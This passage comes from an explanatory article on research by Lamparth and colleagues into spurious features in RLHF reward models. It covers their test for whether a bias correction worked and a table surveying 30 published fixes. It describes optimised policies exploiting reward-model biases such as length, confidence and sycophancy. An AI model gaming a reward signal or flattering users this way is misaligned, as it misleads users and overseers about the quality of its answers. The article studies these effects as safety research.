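Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring only the optimised policies' responses. Developers train one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compare the two policies' true reward and their average level of every other spurious feature. This result follows almost directly from how the researchers define the outcomes, but it gives a practical test. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy,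 and using two or more reference policies. The bias can still shift unnoticed to a spurious feature that developers don't track.

They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. In the four-response example, halving all the scores at β = 0.5 has the same effect as raising β to 1, so it would lift the mean true reward from −1.44 to 0.39 without correcting either error. An improvement after a fix can therefore be mistaken for evidence that the feature was harmful when the fix has only weakened the optimisation.

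This argument needs parts of both explanations. The reward model must have learned to reward a spurious feature, and the harm from that feature, or from removing it, depends on how the policy's responses differ from those used to measure that harm. The responses can differ without being unfamiliar. In the example above, every combination of features can occur in the test set and only their frequencies change, which is a covariate shift without a gap in support.

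### What thirty published fixes measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but other spurious features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the fix's effect on true reward | 13 |

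Two of the five failures appeared only in the researchers' own best-of-n tests, and one of these involved a method that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had proposed themselves. Another failure occurred when Bu and colleagues tried Singhal and colleagues' method of balancing the preference data by length. The resulting policy won 25 percent of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 45 percent. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, against 198 for the model it started from, so the balancing had apparently overcorrected for length.

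The twelve works with gains support the spurious-feature explanation more strongly than the lack of certification suggests. In Liu, Xiong and colleagues' *RRM*, one of the twelve, extra training pairs taught the reward model to ignore properties unrelated to the prompt. The resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent, and its answers got shorter. Some other bias may have grown at the same time, since they tracked only length in the policy's responses. That bias would have had to either raise the judge's ratings too or lower the win rate by less than the other changes raised it.
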